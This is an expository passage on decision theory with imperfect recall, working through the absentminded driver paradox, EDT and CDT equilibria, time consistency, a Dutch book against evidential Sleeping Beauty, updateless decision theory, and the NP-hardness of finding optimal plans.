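W(q) = 4 · q(1 − q) + 1 · q² = 4q − 3q²,

whatever plan he set out with. The only EDT equilibrium is q = 2/3, and he values it at 4/3, just as he did in the bar. A driver who cannot randomize compares W(0) = 0 with W(1) = 1 and keeps to "never exit", the plan that the CDT test rejected.

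### Why the test comes down to ex ante utility

It is no accident that W matched the driver's ex ante utility. In general,

U(x[I→α]) = K + Q(I) · W(α),

where K is the contribution of the paths that avoid I. On those paths the agent never acts at I, so α has no effect on K, and it has none on Q(I) either. The α that maximizes W is therefore the α that maximizes U.

Suppose, for instance, that on half of all nights a friend drives the man home before he reaches the highway, for a payoff of 2. His ex ante utility is then ½ · 2 + ½ · (4q − 3q²). At an intersection he knows that no friend came, so he maximizes only 4q − 3q², and the best q is still 2/3.

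Tewolde and colleagues conclude that a plan is an EDT equilibrium exactly when, at each information set, its probabilities maximize U with those at all other sets held fixed. Sets that play never reaches meet this condition automatically, because U there is the same for every α. The EDT test compares the plan with every alternative at the set, however distant, whereas the CDT test depends on the slope of U at the plan.

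The condition also describes a team game in which each information set has its own player, who chooses the probabilities for that set, and every player's payoff is U. The EDT equilibria are the Nash equilibria of this game. Gilboa's two agents represented separate visits to one information set, whereas here a single player chooses for all the visits to its set. Each player assumes that its own choice applies at every visit, but takes the other players' choices as given. The agent thus reasons evidentially within an information set and holds its behaviour at other sets fixed, as a causal reasoner would.

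### A game with a product in its payoff

Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the difference between the tests with a small game that has two information sets. The first offers L, C and R, and the second offers X and Y. If the agent starts with L, it faces the first set again without knowing that it has been there. Two paths have a nonzero payoff: L, then R, then X pays 5, and R followed directly by Y pays 1. Using each letter for the probability of its action,

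U = 5 · L · R · X + R · Y.

An agent plans to play R and then X, which earns 0, and considers playing L at the first information set instead. A causal reasoner supposes that it will play L once and then return to the plan, so it expects to play L, R, X and earn 5. An evidential reasoner supposes that it will play L both times it reaches the set, so it expects to earn 0.

The plan (C, X), which is to choose C and then X, also earns 0. It is a CDT equilibrium because no single change of action helps. The agent visits the first set once, and a single L there leads to C on the second visit, while a single R leads to X. Both give a payoff of 0. A payoff of 5 requires L on one visit and R on the next.

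For an evidential reasoner with X fixed at the second set, W = 5 · L · R. Each pure action gives 0, so C is as good as L or R. An even mix of L and R gives 5 · ½ · ½ = 5/4, so the plan fails. Checking pure actions is not enough here because a path can use the mixture twice, which can produce a sequence that neither action produces by itself. It is enough in the CDT test, where the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its actions.

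Even a small shift away from C increases the agent's utility. If the agent moves probability ε from C and splits it evenly between L and R, its utility becomes 5 · (ε/2)² = 1.25ε², which is 0.0125 when ε = 0.1. The gain has no first-order term in ε, so a test based on slopes does not detect it.

The plan (R, Y) is worth 1. With Y fixed, U equals the probability of R, so the agent cannot do better at the first set than always choosing R. With R fixed, U equals the probability of Y, so it cannot do better at the second set than always choosing Y. The plan therefore passes, but it is not the best plan, because mixing L and R evenly and then choosing X is worth 5/4. The agent has to change its behaviour at both sets to get there from (R, Y). Making only the first change earns ½, and making only the second earns 0.

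| Plan | U | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Ex ante optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Even mix of L and R, then X | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |

An agent could look for an EDT equilibrium by improving its plan at one information set at a time. From (C, X), the best change at the first set leads to the plan worth 5/4. From (C, Y), the best change leads to (R, Y), where the search stops. Utility rises at every step, so the search never returns to an earlier plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that when the number of actions per set is bounded, finding an approximate EDT equilibrium is complete for PLS, a class of problems that stepwise improvement eventually solves but may take an enormous number of steps to do so.

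Without a bound on the number of actions, even a single step can be hard. A tree with one information set has no other information sets to hold fixed, so its EDT equilibria are exactly the ex ante optimal plans. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard even in such trees.

### How the three concepts are nested

Every ex ante optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The table reflects this general result, which Tewolde and colleagues credit to earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

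The first half follows from the reduction to U. No plan has a higher U than an optimal plan, so changing an optimal plan at a single information set cannot raise U, which is the condition for an EDT equilibrium.

For the second half, suppose that an EDT equilibrium fails the CDT test at some set I. As in the proof that optimal plans pass that test, moving a little probability at every visit to I from an action in use to one with a higher value raises U. This changes the plan only at I, so the original plan did not maximize U over the probabilities at I and was not an EDT equilibrium.

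A single agent that can randomize always has an optimal plan, and every optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium, so an EDT equilibrium always exists. However, not every EDT equilibrium is optimal, and (R, Y) is a counterexample. Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, but (C, X) is a CDT equilibrium that is not an EDT equilibrium.

Without absentmindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. Each path then crosses I at most once, so the reach probability equals the visit frequency and the two rules for beliefs agree. The two suppositions are also equivalent, because an agent that changes its action at every point of I changes it at most once on any path. W(α) is then the average of the values V(a) from the CDT test, and checking pure actions is enough for both tests.

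### A sure loss in the white and black rooms

An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence of what it chooses in other situations that look the same. It is not obvious why the inference should apply only to those situations. Someone who would accept a bet in a white room would probably accept the same bet in a black one, and this is a problem for evidential reasoners.

The trouble is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that halfers who follow EDT are immune to Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and so are thirders who follow CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer answer, relies on the pairing of that answer with EDT. A well-known Dutch book against halfers works only against those who follow CDT, and the paper argues that CDT does not suit the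 problem. But Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer (2015) drops that assumption in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. This gives four equally likely outcomes: white then grey, white then black, black then white, and black then grey.

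If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out only "black then grey". Each of the other three outcomes contains exactly one waking in a white room, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. Halfers and thirders should agree on this, so their dispute does not affect what follows.

A bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet. He offers bet 1 once, before the experiment. It costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Bet 2 costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room has the opposite colour. He offers bet 2 at every waking in a white or black room and never in a grey one.

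| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 is worth ½ · 22 − ½ · 20 = 1 on average, so Beauty accepts it whichever theory she follows. In the white room, a causal reasoner counts only the present bet, so she values it at ⅔ · 9 − ⅓ · 24 = −2 and declines it.

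An evidential reasoner notices that the experiment treats white and black symmetrically. If she accepts in a white room, she expects to accept in a black room too, so she wins twice when the colours are opposite. She therefore values accepting at ⅔ · 18 − ⅓ · 24 = 4, and she accepts. She would accept in a black room for the same reasons, so she loses 2 however the coins land.

The bookmaker needs to know only what Beauty knows, so he could sleep, wake and forget along with her. She would take the bets even if he had shown her the whole schedule in advance. On Sunday she can see that accepting bet 2 in both rooms is a bad policy, worth ½ · 18 − ½ · 24 = −3. In the white room the same policy looks good because she still counts what she would win in black rooms but has ruled out "black then grey", the only outcome in which accepting in a black room loses money.

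The formula U = K + Q(I) · W(α) shows where the error is. Beauty sees a white room with probability 3/4, so those outcomes contribute ¾ · 4 = 3 to the policy's ex ante value. The outcome without a white room contributes K = ¼ · (−24) = −6, for a total of −3. Maximizing W is sure to maximize U only if K stays constant. If she supposes that her choice in the white room also determines her choice in the black one, K changes with that choice.

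The example also works without forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think exactly alike and share a bank account, one of whom wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. If each assumes that the other will do as she does, they accept the same bets as Beauty and suffer the same loss. Conitzer is more cautious about this version, because a sure loss by a pair less clearly shows that either of them is irrational. But the two women want exactly the same thing, so they can't blame the loss on conflicting interests, as players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can.

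### Which decisions move together

The EDT equilibrium avoids the Dutch book. White, black and grey are separate information sets, and no path visits any of them twice, so EDT and CDT equilibria coincide. Accepting in the white room lowers Beauty's expected payoff by 2 when her behaviour in the black room is held fixed, and she declines in both rooms.

Conitzer finds this way out unappealing. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of some relevant difference between the two sides. A brain scan could reveal such a difference for Beauty, for example if separate regions make her decisions in white and black rooms. But a scan could also show that colour has no influence on her decisions, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one such case to be a problem for EDT.

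This seems right about evidence. If a person treats her present choice as evidence of what she does elsewhere, she cannot simply decide that it is no evidence of what she does in a room with walls of a different colour. The rule that the agent keeps to the plan at other information sets is therefore an added assumption that does not follow from EDT. It makes the EDT equilibrium a well-behaved test of plans, but a defender of the test cannot justify the assumption just by saying that an agent's choices are evidence about one another.

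Caspar Oesterheld, who is generally sympathetic to EDT, argues in *Naturalized induction* that the theory recommends immediately modifying oneself to be "updateless", which means continuing to judge policies from the standpoint one had before making an observation. An evidential Beauty would choose on Sunday to bind herself to decline bet 2, but this protects her only if she has the means to bind herself before the experiment starts. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* instead responds to Dutch-book objections of this general kind by defending evidential reasoners who update on their own existence and position.

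Oesterheld also has a proposal that would help Beauty in the white room itself. It comes from *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), which Johannes Treutlein linked on the AI Alignment Forum, and was originally made for a purpose unrelated to Conitzer's example. Roughly, an agent should identify with every object in the world whose behaviour is perfectly correlated with its own. Beauty in the white room would then identify with Beauty in the black room too. She could no longer rule out "black then grey", since someone she counts as herself makes a decision there. Her probability that the colours are opposite would return to 1/2, accepting would be worth −3, and she would decline. In the formula, W would again contain every outcome in which her choice makes a difference, and K would again be constant.

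The drawback is that Beauty must ignore the colour of a room she can see. Conitzer objects to a similar move, in which she groups white and black wakings together and leaves out the grey ones. This also brings the probability back to 1/2, but the grouping is hard to justify without mentioning the bets, and her beliefs about the coins should not depend on which bets are on offer. Oesterheld's criterion is less arbitrary because it refers to correlations instead of bets, but her beliefs about the coins still depend on how she makes decisions.

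Another difficulty is that the criterion requires perfect correlation. Conitzer notes that the Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would decide the same way in the other room. Accepting is then worth about 3.9 instead of 4, and she has no perfectly correlated counterpart to identify with.

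## Changing the present action and later ones

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver takes his move at the other intersection as given, even if he has yet to make it. One might instead let an agent that reconsiders choose a new plan for its present action and all later ones, whether at the same information set or at others.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan *time consistent* if no revision of this kind looks better than carrying on. The test starts from a plan x and uses the same beliefs as the CDT test, so the agent thinks it is at the point h of information set I with probability P(h)/F(I). Let U(y | h) be the expected payoff from h onward if the agent follows plan y from there. Then x is time consistent if

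Σ [P(h)/F(I)] · U(x | h) ≥ Σ [P(h)/F(I)] · U(y | h)

for every plan y and every information set I that play reaches under x. The beliefs on both sides come from the old plan x, because a new plan cannot change how the agent got to where it is.

### The driver exits too often

Suppose the driver believes with probability a that he is at the first intersection, and considers continuing with probability q from now on. At the first intersection the new rule covers both of his moves and is worth 4q − 3q². At the second it covers only the last move and is worth 4 − 3q. He therefore expects

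a(4q − 3q²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3q) = 4(1 − a) + (7a − 3)q − 3aq².

This is highest at q = (7a − 3)/(6a), or at q = 0 if a is below 3/7. If he arrived with the plan p, generalized thirding gives a = 1/(1 + p), and the formula simplifies to q = (4 − 3p)/6.

| Old plan p | Belief a | Value of keeping p | Best new plan q | Value of switching to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.64 | 4/9 | 1.64 |
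| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.60 | 1/3 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/6 | 2.04 |

A time consistent plan must satisfy p = (4 − 3p)/6, so the only one is p = 4/9. The driver then exits with probability 5/9, and his ex ante utility is 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19. This is less than the 5/4 he would get by tossing a fair coin and the 4/3 he would get from the optimal plan, which is not time consistent.

The optimal plan would pass if a were 1, but then the driver would have to be certain that he was at the first intersection, which Piccione and Rubinstein find unreasonable. The plan also fails under generalized double halving, which gives a = 2/3 and therefore a best new probability of continuing of 5/12.

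The driver exits more often when he chooses on the road because he counts the loss at the second intersection twice. If he continues slightly more often, he gains 4 − 3p per unit of probability at the first intersection and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The ex ante slope is therefore (4 − 3p) − 3p, which is zero at 2/3. On the road, he counts the loss at the second intersection as a future loss in case he is at the first, and again as a present loss in case he is at the second. His slope, multiplied by the visit frequency, is therefore (4 − 3p) − 3p − 3p = 4 − 9p, which is zero at 4/9. The CDT test avoids this double counting because it counts each move only once, as a present move.

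A driver who carries out the revision also does worse than he expected. At p = 2/3 he expects to gain 0.2 by switching to q = 1/3. But he always reaches the first intersection first, so if he switches there and keeps to the new rule, his expected payoff for the night is U(1/3) = 1 instead of 4/3.

### Why let the choice reach forward?

In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) objects to the view, which he finds in much of the debate, that there is "one true way" to model how an agent with imperfect recall perceives its situation. Piccione and Rubinstein report in their reply to critics that the driver in Lipman's model, whose choice covers the current intersection and any later one, again exits with probability 5/9. They cite Lipman and the game theorist Ken Binmore for arguments that a plan other than the ex ante optimal one can be reasonable. They also agree with Binmore that the right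 way to proceed will stay unclear until there are satisfactory models of players as algorithms.

Aumann, Hart and Perry object that a choice extending beyond the present intersection requires a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what process would convince the driver that a change he makes now is a one-off and not evidence of what he will do later, when the circumstances will be identical.

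This defence can rest on either of two assumptions, and both have problems. The first is that the driver can commit himself to a rule. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that an agent that knows it may revise its plan again is naive to expect commitment, and the driver can revise his at the next intersection. The second is that he predicts he will reason the same way next time. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning, if he would now choose 1/3, he should suppose that he also chose 1/3 at any earlier intersection. He can then no longer base his belief about where he is on the plan p = 2/3. A driver who applies the prediction to both earlier and later intersections ends up using the EDT test and continues with probability 2/3.

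Piccione and Rubinstein's most concrete argument for revising later moves involves a computer program. The program takes the three payoffs in a problem with the same form as the driver's and outputs a "rational" probability of continuing. The driver runs it at each intersection. He can then type Y to act on the output, or N to erase the program and install another that always continues with some fixed probability p*. It seems that someone with a rational program should type Y whatever p* is.

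If the program outputs 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, Y is worth 8/5 to him. N is worth (8 + 6p* − 9p*²)/5, which is larger for every p* strictly between 0 and 2/3. For example, N is worth 9/5 if p* is 1/3. Y is always the right answer only if the program exits with probability 5/9. (The reply has "continue" here where it should have "exit". A driver who continued with probability 5/9 would prefer to switch to continuing with probability 7/18.) Piccione and Rubinstein don't conclude that 5/9 is the rational answer, since it would fail other tests. An obvious one is to make the same offer in the bar, where a driver whose program outputs 4/9 would exchange it for one that continues with probability 2/3.

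The program needs no wizardry, because erasing it at the first intersection changes what happens at the second. But it also gives the driver a kind of memory. Once he has typed N, he will not see the question again, so he can learn something about his past from whether it appears. Suppose p* is 1/3 and he believes that he types N whenever he sees the question. Then if he sees it, he must be at the first intersection, where N is worth U(1/3) = 1. Typing Y just this once, and N at the second intersection, is worth 2/3 · (4 · 2/3 + 1 · 1/3) = 2. So he should type Y, but if he is a driver who types Y, he should type N. The driver without a randomizing device faces the same circularity, which makes the program a doubtful argument for 5/9.

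### A pure plan that fails

The conflict can arise even when the best plan does not randomize. In the earlier example, U = a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the probabilities of going left at the two information sets. The best plan is to always go left. It passes the CDT test but is not time consistent, because going right from now on looks worth 1.5, while continuing to go left is worth 1. An agent that always acted on this calculation would go right on its first visit, which ends the game with a payoff of 0.

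The time consistent plan is again a poor one. At the second set, left is worth a and right is worth 3(1 − a), so the agent goes right whenever a is below 3/4. Suppose that at the first set the agent switches to going left with probability r there and always right at the second. This is worth 3(1 − r)(r + a)/(1 + a), which is highest at r = (1 − a)/2. The revised plan equals the old one only if a = 1/3. The only plan that passes is a = 1/3 with b = 0. It passes because its value at the first set is 1, and switching to "always left" would also be worth 1. Its ex ante utility is 3 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/3, against 1 for the plan the test rejects.

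### The match-nature game

An agent can also want to revise a best plan when it never visits the same information set twice. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) presents Piccione and Rubinstein's example of this as the "match-nature" game. Chance goes left or right with equal probability. The agent sees the move and can stop, for a payoff of 2, or go on. If it goes on, it forgets what chance did and must choose left or right itself. If chance went left, the agent gets 3 for choosing left and −6 for choosing right. If chance went right, the agent gets −2 for choosing left and 4 for choosing right.

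| Plan | Payoff if chance goes left | Payoff if chance goes right | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after left; go on after right and choose right | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Go on after left and choose left; stop after right | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always go on and choose left | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Always go on and choose right | −6 | 4 | −1 |

The first plan is best. But when the agent sees chance go left, it would rather go on and choose left, which yields 3 instead of 2. When it sees chance go right, it does best to go on and choose right, which yields 4. The agent always reaches one of these two situations, and a time consistent plan would have to be best in both. The agent would then have to choose both left for certain and right for certain at the same later information set, so no time consistent plan exists.

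Unlike the driver, this agent would gain if it could revise its plan. It would match chance every time and earn ½ · 3 + ½ · 4 = 3.5, more than under any plan available at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein infer that a complete description of the problem should specify when the agent may decide and whether it can use what it knows now to influence a later choice. According to Halpern and Pass, Joseph Halpern objected in 1997 that an agent that can switch plans, and always knows which one it is using, knows more than its information sets allow. At the later set, the agent could infer that chance went left from knowing that it is now on the plan that chooses left.

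### When the two standards agree

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 gives two conditions under which a plan is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. First, there is no absentmindedness. Second, if two points in one information set lie on paths that separated at a chance move, the agent must have passed through the same information sets on the way to both. The match-nature game violates the second condition because the agent can reach the last information set from either "chance went left" or "chance went right".

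Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, states more simply that the agent must remember everything it has observed but may forget what it did. Kline had shown in 2002 that a weaker condition is enough. The agent may also forget some of what it learned, as long as it forgets some of its own past actions along with it.

To see why the conditions work, suppose an optimal plan is not time consistent, so that switching to another plan at some information set X looks better. A combined plan that follows the old plan until X and the new one afterwards would raise ex ante utility. But the agent may be unable to carry it out, because some later information set may contain both points that come after X and points that do not, and the combined plan could require different actions at them. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore divide every such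 set in two, which makes the combined plan a proper plan in an altered problem. Without absentmindedness, some pure plan in the altered problem is at least as good as the combined plan.

Consider two paths that lead to different halves of a divided set. Only one passes through X, so by the second condition they cannot separate at a chance move. They must separate at one of the agent's own moves, where a pure plan follows only one branch. The pure plan therefore reaches at most one half of any divided set, so the agent can carry it out in the original problem too. This contradicts the assumption that the old plan was optimal.

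The other direction is easier. Under the same conditions, the agent's choices don't affect which information set it reaches first. A time consistent plan is optimal from each of these first sets onward, so it is optimal overall.

Outside these conditions, a time consistent plan can be suboptimal even without absentmindedness. Kline describes a one-player problem in which one such plan is worth 3/2 and another plan is worth 2. He attributes the gap to the difference between doing best for the rest of a game and doing best for the whole game.

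### Revising only what the old plan leaves open

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, thinks that time consistency allows for revisions that the agent could not carry out. In his version of the match-nature game, the agent first chooses whether to take 3 and end the game or to play. If it plays, it sees chance move left or right and can then leave with 2 or go on. If it goes on, it forgets what chance did and chooses left or right itself. Matching chance pays 5 on the left and 6 on the right, and a mismatch pays 0. The best plan is to play, leave after a left move, and go on and choose right after a right move. This plan is worth ½ · 2 + ½ · 6 = 4.

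If chance moves left, the agent might want to go on and then choose left, for a payoff of 5. But at the last information set it will see no sign that it changed its mind, so it will assume that it followed the plan, conclude that chance went right, and choose right. The problem is even clearer for a team in which a second player makes the last choice, because that player would take the first player's going on as a signal that chance had gone right.

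Battigalli therefore proposes *constrained time consistency*. An agent that reconsiders may change its present action and its behaviour at information sets that the old plan never reaches. Everywhere else it expects to follow the old plan, even on later visits to its present information set. In the example, if the agent went on after a left move, it would now choose right and get a payoff of 0, so the best plan is constrained time consistent.

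He proves that every optimal plan passes this test and that, with perfect recall, the test agrees with ordinary time consistency. The driver has a single information set, which every plan reaches, so for him the test is the same as the CDT test and gives p = 2/3.

The two tests can differ when a plan leaves some information sets unreached. Suppose an agent can stop and earn 2, or go left or right. If it doesn't stop, it forgets which way it went and chooses between left and right again. The payoff is 3 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice, and 0 for one of each. Consider the plan that stops at once but would choose left at the later information set. It is a CDT equilibrium, because going left now would earn 1 and going right would earn 0. It fails Battigalli's test, because under that test the agent may change both choices and earn 3 by going right twice.

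Battigalli's reason is that merely being at the later set would show the agent that it had abandoned its plan, and it could then work out which better plan had replaced it. This assumes that the agent remembers the original plan, and he grants that how far it can trust such a signal depends on the payoffs. He shows that if an agent knows it is at the start and can end the problem immediately, a plan to end it there passes only if that plan is optimal. In general, though, poor plans can pass. In his version of the match-nature game, the plan to play, go on only if nature moves left, and then choose left is worth ½ · 5 + ½ · 2 = 3.5, and no revision he allows improves it.

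Piccione and Rubinstein accept the idea for teams whose members cannot communicate well, but deny that an agent unable to pass on information must also be unable to pass on orders. An officer who sees the battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery, but can still order it to fire. Similarly, a person may be unable to memorize a long report, but can remember what it led him to decide.

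These cases are real, but forgetting a report while remembering its conclusion is a different state of mind from forgetting both. An artillery officer who receives an order can tell the two situations apart, at least well enough to act correctly, so they no longer belong to one information set. Battigalli similarly argues that if the agent can influence its later beliefs, the tree should include the means of doing so, which makes it a different decision problem. His restriction follows if one takes the information sets literally, but Piccione and Rubinstein's example shows that those sets may describe a particular person poorly.

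### Replanning only at the first visit

Halpern (1997) still lets the agent revise later moves, but only on its first visit to an information set. For the driver, this means setting a = 1 in the formula above, which gives q = (7 − 3)/6 = 2/3, so he keeps the plan he made in the bar. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's summary, Halpern shows that optimality and this form of time consistency coincide for a class of problems with "partial recall", including the driver's.

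They find the belief behind it hard to justify. The driver might infer from his wish to change the plan that he is at the first intersection, since he would have made any change at the first opportunity. But then he should also draw conclusions from having no such wish. If he reviews the plan and is content with it, he could just as well be at the second intersection, so he has no grounds for setting a = 1.

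Halpern and Pass don't need the driver to believe that he is at the first intersection. They interpret the probability assigned to each intersection as the chance that he reaches it at some time, given that he reaches the information set at all, rather than the chance that he is there now. Under his best plan, these probabilities are 1 for the first intersection and 2/3 for the second, and they need not add up to 1. To evaluate a new plan, Halpern and Pass start each path at its first point in the information set, so the driver's value for a new rule q is 4q − 3q².

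This answers the objection about belief, but only by judging the plan from the outset instead of from wherever the driver is. It also doesn't help in the match-nature game, where every visit is a first visit and the agent still wants to revise. Halpern and Pass therefore also rule out any switch that would have the agent act differently at two points of the same information set.

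## Keeping to the plan that was best at the start

Halpern and Pass get the driver back to p = 2/3 by limiting when he may replan and what he may change. On a simpler view, the agent never replans. It works out the ex ante optimal plan and carries it out, and needs no equilibrium test along the way.

### The case for not reconsidering

The view rests on one of the two conflicting principles in the driver's paradox, that an agent has no reason to revise its best plan unless its information or preferences change. At the intersection neither has changed, and it is hard to see what else could have made the plan worse than an alternative. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the ex ante optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

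Some agents learn things on the way. If a friend sometimes drives the man home, then he learns when he reaches an intersection that no friend came tonight. But the tree includes everything the agent might observe, and a plan already contains a response to each observation, so what he learns only determines which part of the plan he carries out.

The results also favour this view. However the driver reasons on the road, he continues with some probability p, and over many nights he averages U(p). In 900 nights the best plan earns about 1,200, while the time consistent plan, p = 4/9, earns about 1,067. Any reasoning he uses must treat the two intersections alike, so none can average more than the best plan. He can know this without settling how likely he is to be at the first intersection, or whether he controls his later moves. On this view, a driver without a randomizing device should never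 exit, whereas no plan available to him passes the CDT test.

The driver who never exits can still calculate that exiting here is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, and this view tells him to ignore those numbers without explaining what is wrong with them. A defender can say that the 2 comes from exiting at one intersection while continuing at the other, which he could never have chosen as a policy. That seems right, but it is already a claim about what he controls, which is the question the equilibrium tests try to answer. After their remark about the normative rule, Piccione and Rubinstein say that they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

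### Choosing without updating

An agent that committed to a plan in the bar may wonder, once on the road, why it should keep to it. *Updateless decision theory* makes the commitment unnecessary. An agent that follows this theory finds the rule for turning observations into actions that has the highest expected payoff, judged from before it observed anything. It then does what that rule prescribes for its present observation, rather than choosing the action that is best given its present beliefs. It can repeat the whole calculation at every intersection, so it only has to know the tree and need not remember having made a plan.

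We can write the driver's night as a short computer program. The program calls his decision procedure at the first intersection and, if the procedure returns "continue", calls it again at the second. Each call supplies the same observation and a fresh random number. The procedure searches for the rule that gives the whole program the highest average payoff. That rule returns "exit" for one third of the random numbers.

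This calculation does not use the probability that the driver is at the first intersection. That may seem a defect, since it seems reasonable for him to ask whether he is there, and the answer ought to affect what he does. One reply is that payoffs are assigned to whole nights, and on some nights he is at both intersections, one after the other, so "I am at the first intersection" is neither simply true nor simply false of the night. This reply explains why he can choose well without the probability, but not what he should believe about where he is.

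The updateless rule also avoids Conitzer's Dutch book, in which an evidential Beauty in a white room accepts bet 2 because she has ruled out the outcome "black then grey". An updateless Beauty may believe that this outcome did not occur, but she still counts it when she chooses. Accepting bet 2 in both coloured rooms costs her 3 on average, and accepting it only in white rooms costs ¼ · (24 − 9 − 9) = 1.5. She therefore declines it everywhere and keeps bet 1, which is worth 1. She can do this without binding herself on Sunday or assuming that her choices in the two rooms are unrelated.

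### An offer that changes the problem

Piccione and Rubinstein's computer program example seems to count against the optimal plan. At each intersection, the driver can type Y to act on the program's answer, p = 2/3, or N to continue with probability p* for the rest of the night. If p* is 1/3, N looks better, with an expected payoff of 9/5 against 8/5 for Y, even though it seemed that a rational driver should always type Y.

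A defender of ex ante optimality should apply the standard to the whole problem, with the offer included. Suppose the driver types N with probability s whenever he sees the question. If he types N at the first intersection, the night is worth U(1/3) = 1. If he types Y there, he reaches the second intersection with probability 2/3, where N is worth 3 and Y is worth 2. His ex ante utility is therefore

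s · 1 + (1 − s) · ⅔ · [3s + 2(1 − s)] = 4/3 + s/3 − 2s²/3.

Always typing Y gives a utility of 4/3, and always typing N gives 1. The maximum utility is 11/8, at s = 1/4. This is 1/24 more than the best plan can earn in the original problem, because the offer provides memory.

So a rational driver should sometimes type N, and this is not evidence against 2/3 as the answer to the problem without the offer. The intuition that he should always type Y was mistaken because the keys give him more options. If he learns of the offer only on the road, he has new information and a reason to plan again.

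### Any polynomial can be a decision problem

An agent has to find the best plan before it can carry it out. The driver can find it by taking a single derivative, but in larger trees the task is as hard as maximizing polynomials in general.

The probabilities that an agent can assign to the actions at one information set form a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three, and a higher-dimensional analogue for more. A plan takes one point from the simplex of each information set, so the set of all plans is a product of simplices. Ex ante utility is a polynomial over this set, and every such polynomial is the ex ante utility of some tree. In their 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues construct such a tree for the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1.

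1. Give each variable its own information set with two actions, left and right. The variable is the probability of going left there.
2. Let chance begin by picking one of the two terms, each with probability 1/2. The agent does not see which.
3. If chance picks 2x²y, the agent faces the x set twice and then the y set. Going left all three times pays 4.
4. If chance picks −3xyz, the agent faces the x, y and z sets once each. Going left all three times pays −6.
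5. Going right at any point ends play with a payoff of 0.

The ex ante utility is ½ · 4x²y + ½ · (−6)xyz, which is the original polynomial. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because chance picks each term half the time. The best plan is to go left at the x and y sets and right at the z set, which gives a utility of 2.

A tree built this way is not much larger than the polynomial written out in full. A fast general method for finding best plans would therefore also maximize polynomials quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

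### Why the best plan may be out of reach

Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such methods can solve. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, even if finding it takes a long time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP.

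An agent with perfect recall can find its best plan in polynomial time. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that with imperfect recall, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any plan reaches a given target value. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues gave a proof that starts from 3SAT, an NP-complete problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

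Such a list can be turned into a tree in which chance picks a clause at random and the agent then sets the clause's three variables, one after another. Each variable has one information set, so the agent knows which variable it is setting but not which clause it is in. It earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the clause could always satisfy it, but this one has to give a variable the same value in every clause, so a pure plan amounts to one assignment. A plan with utility 1 exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole list. Randomizing does not help, because if a randomized plan never fails, neither does any pure plan built from the actions it uses.

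No path in this tree visits an information set twice, so the problem is hard even without absentmindedness. It also stays NP-hard in trees with only one information set and a depth of three moves.

Getting close to the best plan is also hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that, with payoffs from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a tree where some plan reaches the target from one where every plan falls short by a fixed margin, for any margin below 1/8. The 3SAT tree shows why the limit is 1/8. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each variable satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight combinations of values fails. The agent can therefore get 7/8 without any calculation, but it is hard to tell whether another plan would do noticeably better.

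Deciding the question exactly, with no margin, may be harder still. That problem is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, a class that contains NP and consists of questions about whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities.

These are worst cases, and some kinds of forgetting are harmless. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note that an agent can find its best plan in polynomial time if it meets Kline's weaker condition, which says that the agent forgets something it learned only if it also forgets some of its own moves.

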